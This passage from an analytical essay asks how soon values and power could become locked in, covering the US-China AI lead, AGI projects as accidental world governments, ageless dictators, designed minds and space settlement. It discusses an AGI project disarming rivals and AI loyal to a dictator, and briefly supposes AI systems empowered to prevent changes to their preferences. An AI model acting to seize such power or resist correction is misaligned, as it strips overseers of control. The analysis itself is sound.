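The leading AI companies are close in capability. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if that is right, two leading rivals are very different from the monopoly in Davidson's example.

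The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier of its general capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, Rodriguez puts the gap at about six and a half months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) suggests that it could widen to nine months as the United States tightens its controls.

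The gap looks much smaller in the Stanford AI Index, which found that it had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). This percentage comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, but the 39-point difference implies that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Many users' questions are too easy to separate the best models, so this preference rate is compatible with a gap of several months on difficult tasks.

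Copying keeps the American lead over China in AI small. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to Rodriguez. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this advantage would normally give a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies recover around half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling aggressively. The estimate assumes a simple relationship between computing power and progress, but it suggests that even preventing all distillation would only double the present lead.

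Once developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), governments can do little to stop the model from spreading. In the first months of 2026, the best models with published weights were only about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills, which would matter more in a conflict.

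### Would a lead of months be enough?

Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, but one is seven months behind. The value of the lead depends on how much the economy grows in seven months.

| Doubling time of output | Leader's size relative to follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 times | 50% |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 69% |
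| 2 months | 11 times | 92% |
| 1 month | 128 times | 99% |

Binder and others estimate that output in an automated economy would double every one to two years. At that rate, a seven-month lead would not give anyone economic dominance. A 13-month lead would not either, since it would make the leader only about twice as large if output doubled every year. Output would have to double roughly every month for a seven-month lead to become overwhelming, and that would probably require technology far beyond today's robots.

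A lead could matter sooner in software. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants developers to slow down, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If AI made three years of progress in one year, a rival seven months behind would trail by 21 months' worth of progress at the earlier pace. At ten years of progress in one year, the rival would trail by nearly six years' worth. In Davidson and Houlden's forecasts, described earlier, the first speed is more likely than not and the second is possible but unlikely.

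A six-year advantage in hacking, planning and weapons research could be decisive if the leader used it quickly. But turning research into weapons takes time, and the leader's advantage would shrink again once its own progress slowed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into military domination, given that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Those who expect a decisive advantage must assume that AI would overcome all of these limits before rivals could copy it or retaliate.

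Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy, recounts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing a race makes people overestimate the strengths of China, whose companies still lack advanced chips. Uncertainty about how large a lead is enough can itself bring a contest for dominance closer. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Chinese leaders could reasonably see a growing American lead as a threat, even if nobody planned to use it.

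### World government by accident or agreement

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar consider how an AI project could become a world government without setting out to. They argue that whoever ran the first AGI project would by default decide whose instructions its systems followed. If a large intelligence explosion came next, those systems might be able to automate the economy, build an army and disarm other countries before anyone could stop them. The project's leaders could then determine what happened to the world. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative but think the evidence cannot rule it out.

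They consider a private company the least likely to reach this position, because its government could watch it and take it over. A government project would face threats from other countries, which might go to war or withhold parts for making chips unless they got access to the AI. An alliance of governments would be harder to threaten, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer potential enemies.

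An alliance could also create shared rule deliberately. MacAskill and Hadshar see advantages in a coalition of democracies that ran the AGI project under temporary rules and agreed to renegotiate them after a fixed number of years, when its members could use AI to help design something better. Their precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation founded to run communications satellites. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964, and the permanent agreements took effect only in 1973. If a world government took as long to negotiate, talks would have to start well before AGI to finish in time.

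Designing the rules would be hard even for friendly governments. Suppose Norland had 1% of a coalition's population, then used AI to create enough digital citizens to grow its population a hundredfold. Under one person, one vote, it would have just over half of the votes. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore suggest giving each country a fixed share of the votes. But Norland would then have half of the people and 1% of the votes, and a supposedly temporary agreement might preserve that imbalance for a very long time.

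Agreement between rival governments looks much further off. Amodei's plan to slow AI development ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping both rejected his proposal, as Alberto describes. MacAskill accepts in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that an international project could also be slow enough to lose its lead. Negotiating a world government would probably take longer than staging a coup, and the attempt could fail altogether if one country gained a decisive advantage first.

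### When rulers last but their values change

A regime can stay in power while its values change. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but it began replacing collective farming and central planning with markets in the late 1970s. Roman emperors persecuted Christians in 303 and made Christianity the empire's official religion in 380.

Suppose that each year a dictator in Norland has a 0.1% chance of losing power and a 2% chance of abandoning the official creed. If AI or medicine kept the dictator alive, the chance of still being in power after a century would be about 90%, but the chance of still being in power and holding the original creed would be only 12%. Concentrated power could even make values less stable in this respect, because a dictator who has a change of heart can change policy the next day, while one voter among a hundred million cannot.

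The outcome would depend partly on what the AI systems were loyal to. Systems that obeyed the dictator would enforce whatever the dictator came to believe, while systems that obeyed a written constitution might resist a dictator who wanted to change it. A coup based on personal loyalty would therefore leave values open to change until the dictator decided to lock them in. The dictator could also share power or give it up. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a dominant AGI project could hand its models to political leaders or publish them for anyone to use.

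## When could longer lives and designed minds end generational change?

A dictator may never change his mind, but every ruler and voter so far has eventually died and made room for people with other views. Technology could weaken this source of change. Longer lives would keep the old generation in place, and the ability to design new minds would let it choose the next generation's views. How much either would matter depends on how much of the change in values now comes from one generation replacing another.

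### How much change comes from new generations?

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that researchers dropped the question from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Either people had changed their minds, or supporters of the ban had died and younger people with other views had taken their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is the group of people born in a particular year or period.

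Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared the two explanations using people who had answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. Suppose a woman first says that working mothers can't be as close to their children as other mothers, and two years later says they can. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should resemble her second more than her first. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, her first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Of 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, about 40% showed no evidence of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak evidence.

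The same researchers found even less lasting change with a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They analysed each question separately in three groups of respondents, for a total of 536 cases. Settled views explained the answers better in 71% of cases and lasting change did in 16%, with the rest unclear. Only three questions, about reading newspapers, keeping a gun at home and going to bars, pointed to lasting change in all three groups.

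If 1% of adults permanently changed their minds on an issue each year, only 4% would do so during a four-year study like Vaisey and Kiley's, but a third would over 40 years. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that their method can miss such slow change.

Cohort replacement also played the larger role over a longer period. Downey's *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* combined the answers of 64,632 Americans to 53 political and social questions between 1972 and 2024. The average share of conservative answers fell by 16.4 percentage points. Cohort replacement accounted for 11.8 points and people changing their minds accounted for 4.6.

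Older people have not changed their minds quickly on most issues, but attitudes to homosexuality are the main exception. In 1973 only 11.8% of Americans thought sex between adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all", but by 2018, 58.3% did. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, attribute 58% of this change, and 79% of the change after 2002, to shifts within cohorts. They suggest that people responded to new arguments about civil rights, to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and to meeting more openly gay people. Even among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, support for gay marriage rose from 20% to 49% after 2004, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*.

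### An electorate that lives twice as long

Americans can now expect to live about 80 years, as Ramge (2025) notes in *The End of Aging as We Know It*. Suppose everyone in Norland votes from age 18 until they die at 80, and the same number of people turn 18 every year. Each year, one of the electorate's 62 age groups dies and a new one joins, so half of the voters are new after 31 years. If everyone lived to 160, there would be 142 age groups, and replacing half would take 71 years.

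This would not halve the long-run speed of opinion change. Each year's new voters would be a smaller share of the electorate, but they would differ more from the people they replaced, who would have been born 142 years earlier instead of 62. If each year's newcomers differed from the previous year's by a constant amount, the two effects would cancel out, and average opinion would move as fast as before but stay 40 years further behind the young.

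Change would slow during the transition to longer lives. If everyone alive today lived to 160, nobody would die of old age for the next 80 years. Newcomers would join without displacing anyone, and cohort replacement would move average opinion at half its usual speed. Had this happened in 1972, the fall Downey measured would have been roughly 10.5 points instead of 16.4, assuming the same births and the same changes of mind. If nobody ever died, change would continue at half speed as long as people kept having children at the same rate, and newcomers would outnumber the original voters after 62 years. A falling birth rate would slow it further.

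The calculation assumes that 120-year-olds would be as open to persuasion as today's adults. Keskintürk found in *Generational Imprints* (2025) that, after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, attitudes to the police changed more among young white Americans than among older ones. Treatments for ageing might keep older people flexible if the young are more flexible because their brains are young, but would not help if the reason is that the young have not yet settled on a view.

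### Scientists and rulers who never retire

Voting power understates the influence of older people, who often hold senior positions. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. The study compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading figures had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield and other researchers published more (8.6% more on average, in an earlier version of the study). Many of the new papers came from outsiders, drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

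Outsiders apparently avoided challenging the eminent scientists, who do not seem to have used grants or journals to keep them away. The effect is modest and concerns ordinary research in the life sciences. Earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. The economist Bryan Caplan points out on Econlib that when ageing bosses refuse to give younger people a chance, they can start a competing firm. Younger people do not have that option when the old control the state.

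Caplan believes that death has been especially important in totalitarian countries. In a 2005 Econlib preview of his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. He concludes that any technology that helps such regimes solve the succession problem would be very dangerous. He estimates an 80% chance that Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018 if Stalin had succeeded in making himself immortal.

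The researcher Anders Sandberg disagrees in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He used data on political leaders to estimate how age affects their risk of losing power, then modelled a world in which they did not age. This added only about four years to the average dictator's roughly 12 years in power, because most dictators lose power to ambitious people around them rather than dying at home in bed.

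These estimates are far apart. A dictator with an expected 16 years in power and the same risk of losing it every year would have about a 2% chance of lasting the 65 years from Stalin's death in 1953 to 2018. But average time in power would also rise by four years if one dictator in 70 gained 280 years, roughly what Caplan's figure implies for Stalin, and the other 69 gained nothing. Past data cannot rule this out, because none of the rulers in it were ageless. One such dictator in a powerful country could matter more than the other 69.

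Tenure is only part of Caplan's argument. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that prospects after a violent revolution are bleak until the whole founding generation has died. If the founders did not age, a dictator who fell to a rival might be replaced by another true believer. History supports this only in part. Mikhail Gorbachev, who ended one-party rule, was born after the Russian Revolution. But Nikita Khrushchev and Deng had both served their parties for decades before they changed course, so in each case the end of one man's rule was enough to allow major reforms.

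Democracies already force their leaders to hand over power. Since 1950, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, attributes the steady average in democracies to regular turnover. Sandberg suggests extending term limits to other jobs, so that nobody could hold the same job for more than a century.

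### Slower ageing

Researchers can already slow ageing in animals. In 2025 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that two drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened the median lifespan of mice by about 30%. In January 2026 American regulators allowed the company Life Biosciences to begin testing partial reprogramming in people with eye disease. This technique aims to return old cells to a younger state. Neither development shows that a treatment can slow ageing throughout the human body.

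AI could find promising drugs sooner, but researchers would still have to wait for trial participants to age. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. If half of them took a drug that cut the yearly risk of death from 2% to 1.6%, it would prevent about 33 deaths during the trial, barely enough to distinguish from chance. Because the risk of death doubles roughly every eight years as people age, the drug would add only about two and a half years of life. Halving the risk would add eight years. Living to 160 on average would require halving the risk ten times, or a treatment that stopped it from rising with age.

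If AGI arrived in 2030 and found a good drug two years later, a six-year trial could demonstrate a modest slowing of ageing by about 2040. Confirming that people could live to 160 would take much longer, because someone who began treatment at 60 in 2032 would not turn 120 until 2092. Blood tests that estimate biological age might give earlier hints, but researchers would have to wait to learn how well the tests predicted survival. Very long lives could therefore become possible decades before anyone knew, and a dictator could take each promising treatment without waiting for proof.

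### Whole brain emulation

A person whose brain ran on a computer would not age. The first step towards such whole brain emulation is to map how a brain's neurons connect. Researchers published a nearly complete map for a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000, in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion. Between these two maps, the number of neurons doubled every 4.3 years on average, and at that pace researchers would map a human brain around 2107. If AI made the work ten times faster from 2030, they would finish around 2038.

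Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its connections, however. Decades after mapping the worm, researchers still could not fully reproduce its behaviour from the map, which leaves out how strongly each connection acts and how experience changes it. The MICrONS project went further in 2025 with a map of about half a billion connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and its researchers also recorded neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

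AI already helps to trace neurons through brain images, and an industrial explosion could supply more microscopes. Checking whether an emulation had kept the person's values would be harder to speed up, because a small error might matter only in an unusual situation years later. Current imaging methods also require cutting the brain into thin slices, so nobody could compare the emulation's later decisions with the original person's.

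A dictator might be able to use an AGI that imitates him instead of an emulation. In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill imagines Stalin staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, made either by uploading his mind or by training an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. The imitation would require records of what Stalin had said and done rather than a brain scan, so it could become feasible soon after AGI. The records might not show how he would judge a new problem, but a dictator might consider the imitation close enough.

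### Choosing children's genes

Parents already have some influence over their children's genes. By 2025, American companies were selling IVF patients genetic predictions of their embryos' traits, including intelligence. Such predictions are much weaker for personality and political outlook than for traits such as height.

Suppose a genetic score accounts for 1% of the variation in how much people defer to authority, and two average parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. Scores vary about half as much among siblings as among strangers, measured by variance, so the expected gain is 1.54 × √(0.01/2), or 0.11 standard deviations. That would put a typical chosen child at the 54th percentile for deference instead of the 50th. A score that accounted for 10% of the variation would raise this only to the 63rd percentile. Upbringing and experience could still lead many of these children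 to defy authority. MacAskill expects that sufficiently advanced technology would let parents choose their children's preferences, but that would require a far better understanding of how genes and brains produce values.

AI could help find the relevant genes, but researchers would have to wait for children to grow up to see how a new intervention affected their adult values. A child born in 2035 could not vote until 2053 and would reach 55, the average age of a democratic leader, in 2090. Weak genetic selection is feasible now, but it would therefore take at least several decades to set up.

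### AI systems with chosen preferences

Developers already train AI systems to have particular preferences, although the training doesn't always carry over to new situations. These systems need no childhood, and a company can run many copies as soon as it has trained one. MacAskill predicts in a Forethought essay that the vast majority of new minds will probably be AI. If so, training could become the main way one generation shapes the next.

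That would require more reliable alignment, and people would have to give AI systems real authority. In September 2025 Albania's government named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement, but AI systems still have no votes and very little formal power. Better AI research could make them more trustworthy, but legislatures, courts and employers would still decide how much power to hand over. If AGI arrived around 2030, AI systems could do much of a government's work during the 2030s. A genetically selected child born in that decade would not reach the typical age of a leader until half a century later.

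A company can replace an AI model within months and give its successor different preferences, so values could change faster among AI systems than they ever have among people. Designed preferences would stay fixed only if the people who chose them kept making the same choice or gave the systems the power to prevent a different one.

### Preferences that protect themselves

People might also redesign themselves. Today they can change their preferences only in clumsy ways, such as finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious believer could become unable to doubt, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Communities might pressure everyone to permanently adopt whatever views they considered respectable.

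Suppose Ilse modifies her mind to give herself two desires: to obey her religious teacher, and to go on wanting to obey him. Years later, a critic offers to reverse the change. Ilse may understand every argument and still refuse, because she judges the offer by her current desires, and accepting would make her disobedient. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has a reason to accept treatment because her desires conflict. Ilse has removed that kind of conflict. She might still change if her teacher told her to, if someone altered her mind by force, or if she had set the modification to expire.

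Death limits how far such preferences can spread. Suppose 1% of Norland's unmodified adults adopt one each year and nobody gives one up. With present lifespans, only about a quarter of adults would have one at any time, because unmodified young people would keep replacing modified old ones. In a group of people who never died, the share would reach 63% after a century and 95% after three. Longer lives and self-modification would therefore be much more effective together than separately.

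AI systems could probably modify themselves first, since developers can already change the systems' preferences through training. Emulated people could do so only after someone had developed brain emulation and worked out which parts of the model hold a person's values. Biological people would need equally detailed neuroscience and a safe way to alter a living brain, and researchers would have to test that method on people for years.

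### Lock-in without a dictator

Longer lives would entrench values most effectively where a few people already held power for life. In a democracy with regular elections and enough births, longer lives would mainly delay change. Filling a government with copies of one person would also require someone with the power to make all the appointments. A dictator could design new minds that sincerely supported the regime and so needed no surveillance, but MacAskill points out that a free society could also design minds to entrench its prevailing moral norms.

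In 1973, most American adults thought same-sex relations were wrong. If parents had been able to guarantee that their children would always share their view, many would have considered this part of a good upbringing, and no government would have had to force them. Those children would not have grown up more tolerant than their parents, or become more tolerant later.

If all parents passed on their own views, they would preserve a society's disagreements as well as its majority opinion. AI companies and their regulators could narrow the range of values much more, because one decision about training can determine the preferences of millions of copies of an AI system. They could do this with good intentions, by requiring every system to hold the moral views that most people currently find acceptable.

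Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stabilise without much deliberate effort under four conditions: people no longer age, anyone can cheaply align AI with any goal, no goal gives AI systems a competitive advantage, and no important technologies remain to be invented. The first two conditions could be met decades before the last, and in the meantime new inventions could still change the values of people who no longer age.

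## How soon could space settlement fix the division of resources?

People who never aged or changed their minds could still lose their power to a stronger rival. Space settlement might remove that threat. If a settled star system were much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owners could keep it for as long as they liked, and the first division of the galaxy could be permanent.

### How a first division could last

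Defence dominance means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill suggests that the advantage could be permanent between star systems. Owners might later trade star systems or give them away, but what they ended up with would still depend heavily on what they started with.

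The rule for the first division would therefore matter a great deal. Suppose Norland has 5% of the world's people, 20% of its wealth and 60% of its capacity to launch spacecraft when settlement begins. If everyone keeps whatever they reach first, Norland gets about 60% of the stars. If governments auction the stars, it gets about 20%, and if a treaty gives every person an equal share, it gets 5%. If settlement had begun thirty years earlier, another country might have had the best rockets. A treaty could also entrench a mistake because, as MacAskill points out, even a principled procedure might rest on the wrong principles.

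These rules fix how much of the future each owner controls, but the owners' values could still change. A lasting division would lock them in only if something else, such as an AI-run institution, kept those values the same.

### Could anyone conquer a star system?

Distance is the main reason to expect defence dominance. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapons take at least another century to arrive. The defender therefore has at least 200 years to make changes that the attacker cannot see when it launches. The defender can also use the energy of a whole star and repair damage with local materials, while the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space.

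A new settlement would have few of these advantages. A second expedition that arrived a few years after the first might win easily. Lasers would be dangerous even to an established system, because no warning could arrive before their light did. Killing the inhabitants might also be much easier than capturing their star's energy, and a credible threat to kill them could make them surrender that energy.

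Even if a defender needs only a fifth of an attacker's resources, a small owner might not be safe from a large one. One star system could hold off four others of the same size, but an owner with a thousand systems could overwhelm its neighbours one at a time. The first division of resources would last only if the small owners defended one another or the defender's advantage was much greater. An outsider might also take over a system without conquest, by hacking its computers or persuading its rulers. Lasting defence dominance is possible, but nobody can yet show that it is likely, because nobody knows what weapons a technologically mature civilisation would have.

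### Launch, construction and travel

A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about 200,000 years to cross the Milky Way, but the division of the galaxy's resources could be fixed long before anyone arrives. Once probes travel as fast as anyone can make them, a rival that launches later cannot catch up. The timing of lock-in therefore depends mostly on how soon someone can launch such probes in large numbers, which depends on how long it takes to build an energy supply.

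Launching a 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light, with a launcher that wasted half its energy, would take about as much energy as the world now uses in a year and a half. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) therefore proposed building a Dyson swarm, a mass of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

### Dismantling Mercury

In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, automated machines take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors, which power more mining. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes usable power, and a tenth of this power lifts rock into space. Half of the rock can be made into collectors, and processing the material and putting each collector into orbit takes five years. Under these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, and most of it would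 disappear in the last four.

The five years are the delay before new collectors are ready, not the time it takes for the collector area to double. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors would supply about three gigawatts. A tenth of that power could lift about 33 kilograms of rock every second, enough to make about 130 square kilometres of new collectors a year. In the five years before its first batch was ready, the original square kilometre would have lifted enough material for more than 600 others.

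A full swarm would cover about 42 million billion square kilometres, so a swarm that starts at one square kilometre would have to double about 55 times. Doing that in 31 years means doubling about every seven months. The table shows the result for other doubling times. The last column is for two rivals that grow equally fast until they have used up all the sunlight, with one starting a year before the other.

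| Doubling time | Time to build a full swarm | Completion if work began in 2045 | Share of sunlight for the rival that started first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.6 years | 2050 | 99.98% |
| 7 months | 32 years | 2077 | 77% |
| 1 year | 55 years | 2100 | 67% |
| 5 years | 276 years | 2321 | 53% |

A one-year doubling time is close to Binder's estimate for an automated economy on Earth. A one-month doubling time would require much better technology, and it is the only one in the table that would turn a one-year lead into almost complete control. Armstrong and Sandberg studied what the laws of physics allow and did not predict a date. They assumed only that humans could plausibly develop AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia.

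Their model leaves out heat, which is an important limit. Near the end, much of the Sun's power would be going to Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all that power turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and most of Mercury's rock at around 2,000. If every unit of energy used to lift rock also released a unit of heat, keeping the surface at 2,000 kelvin would lengthen the work to about 850 years. Even at 4,000 kelvin, it would take more than 50 years.

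Heat would matter much less for a small swarm. Lifting enough rock for a thousandth of the full swarm would take less than two years at 2,000 kelvin, once the power was available. That fraction would supply about six billion times the power humanity uses today and would be only ten doublings short of a full swarm.

Builders might also avoid Mercury and mine asteroids instead. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures allow for iron collectors half a millimetre thick, but they think a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over a rigid frame, is more likely. A full swarm of such film would weigh about a seventh as much as the asteroid belt, not counting the frames. Asteroids lose heat more easily because they are spread out, and they take far less energy to mine because their gravity is weak.

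Other limits are harder to quantify. The model leaves out the work of building the first mines, launchers and factories, and a shortage of some rare material for electronics could slow every later doubling. The 31-year figure therefore shows how powerful repeated doubling is, but is not a reliable estimate of construction time.

### Probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that in six hours a full Dyson swarm could power the launch of fusion-powered probes to every galaxy they could reach. Two probes would go to each of 762 million galaxies. Each would weigh 15 tonnes, nearly all of it rocket and fuel for slowing down, and would travel at 80% of the speed of light. With fission-powered probes at half the speed of light, the launches would take half an hour but reach only 116 million galaxies. A thousandth of a swarm could power the fusion launches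 in about 250 days.

These figures depend on the weight of the payload, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it weighs 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. With a 500-tonne payload, based on a cautious design from 1980, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years.

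Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so they calculate that about 31 probes would have to be sent to each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive. This number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so if there were ten times as much, each of those galaxies would require hundreds of trillions of probes. Journeys within the Milky Way are far shorter, but the space between its stars is much dustier than the space between galaxies.

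An early launch doesn't guarantee a claim. Suppose Norland sends probes at 80% of the speed of light, and ten years later a rival sends probes at 99%. The rival's probes overtake Norland's after about 42 light years, and almost the whole galaxy lies beyond that. To be sure of reaching the far side of the galaxy first with a ten-year lead, Norland's probes would have to travel at about 99.99% of the speed of light. The contest would therefore stay open until someone launched probes close to the highest practical speed, unless the first mover could also stop its rivals from launching.

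### Earth, the solar system or the galaxy?

A recent argument about space governance divides the contest for control of the long-term future into three stages. First, someone might dominate Earth through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody did, someone might dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If that failed too, the competition would spread to the galaxy. The author guesses that the first stage will decide about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, with almost nothing left for the third. Anyone who controlled even a partial swarm could stop others from leaving for the stars, so an ambitious group would do better to seize the Sun's energy before trying to settle other star systems.

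The author thinks construction of the swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take between 20 and 60 years, so it could be complete between about 2055 and 2120. A small head start might be hard to overcome. If the first mover's collectors grew 80-fold in four years, a rival that started four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. The first mover could disguise its early work as asteroid mining. It could also shade its rivals' collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun, although rivals could respond by moving theirs closer still.

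When a reader asked in the comments on this argument where the range of 20 to 60 years came from, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement based mainly on an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model. Another reader argued that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, so every country with the technology would be racing to grow and none would wait a year to begin. A third thought Earth had so much room for growth that one country might dominate before anyone needed space. A sceptic compared today's space companies to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a giant modern factory, and doubted that anyone could keep such a vast research effort secret.

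The third reader's objection depends partly on how much energy is needed for growth. The sunlight that reaches Earth would support only about 13 doublings of today's energy use, but the Sun's total output would allow another 31. If no country had pulled far ahead by the end of the first 13 doublings, the contest could continue in space for much longer. But with a seven-month doubling time, a year's lead would make the first mover only about three times as large as its rival, so it would still have to shade, threaten or attack the rival to gain full control.

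### American launch dominance

The United States already dominates the launch business. *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (Kadoa, 2026) reports that SpaceX, an American company, carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, 81% of the world total. On November 14, 2026, SpaceX's Starship rocket released satellites in orbit, and the launch tower caught its upper stage when it returned. According to *Starship’s triumph and Vulcan’s failure* (Dreier, 2026), this was the first fully reusable upper stage to return.

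In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how regular Starship flights could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. If everyone else's launches stayed at their 2025 level, SpaceX would have to carry about 53,000 tonnes a year to reach that share, which is 23 times what it carried in 2025 and would take about 530 flights of 100 tonnes each. This is plausible for a reusable rocket, but as of mid-November, SpaceX was carrying cargo at a slower pace in 2026 than in 2025. The US lead also belongs largely to one company. Dreier describes the American government as functionally dependent on SpaceX, which appears to care more about launching its own AI data centres than about carrying other customers' satellites.

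A large lead does not by itself keep others out of space. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, consider two ways a country could exclude its rivals. It could occupy the best orbits and Moon sites, but they estimate that this would add only 5–7% to a rival's costs. It could also put armed satellites in orbit to destroy other countries' rockets during launch. Such a system would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford that and is already pursuing a similar system, Golden Dome, for missile defense.

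A blockade might therefore become feasible before anyone could build a Dyson swarm, but it would be hard to maintain. A satellite in low orbit circles Earth in about an hour and a half and is near any given launch site for only a few minutes, so constant coverage takes many satellites. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that missile defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. They call such a system expensive but brittle, because Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

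Parrack and Davidson discuss jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on American launch sites. Stone and colleagues also assume in their cost estimate that rivals keep using today's fixed launch sites, so mobile launchers could make a blockade more expensive. Interceptors that can destroy a rocket might also destroy a nuclear missile, so other nuclear powers have a strong reason to act before the system is complete. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

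Filling Earth's orbits with debris looks like a worse way to block launches. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that a rocket heading beyond Earth has about a one in two million chance of a mission-ending collision. If space became 500,000 times more dangerous, 78% of launches would still get through, and each successful launch would cost only about 28% more. Roughly a million tons of debris, in the most dangerous sizes and orbits, could stop ordinary rockets altogether, but that is about 350 times what the world launched in 2025. Even then, shielding could protect some rockets. Deliberately releasing fine debris is more worrying, especially if the country responsible had a self-sufficient base beyond Earth and no longer needed to launch from Earth.

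### What space law forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of outer space, including by using or occupying it. It also guarantees every country freedom to explore and use space, so a blockade would violate it. The treaty bans placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not interceptors with conventional warheads. It doesn't mention Dyson swarms, and lawyers could argue about whether capturing most of the Sun's light counts as claiming territory by use.

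The Outer Space Treaty's rules on mining are also disputed. A 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract from asteroids, though nobody can own the asteroids themselves. The United States and its partners in the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, hold that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory, but some lawyers think the treaty forbids it. If the American view prevails, a company could legally turn one asteroid after another into solar collectors without owning the asteroids.

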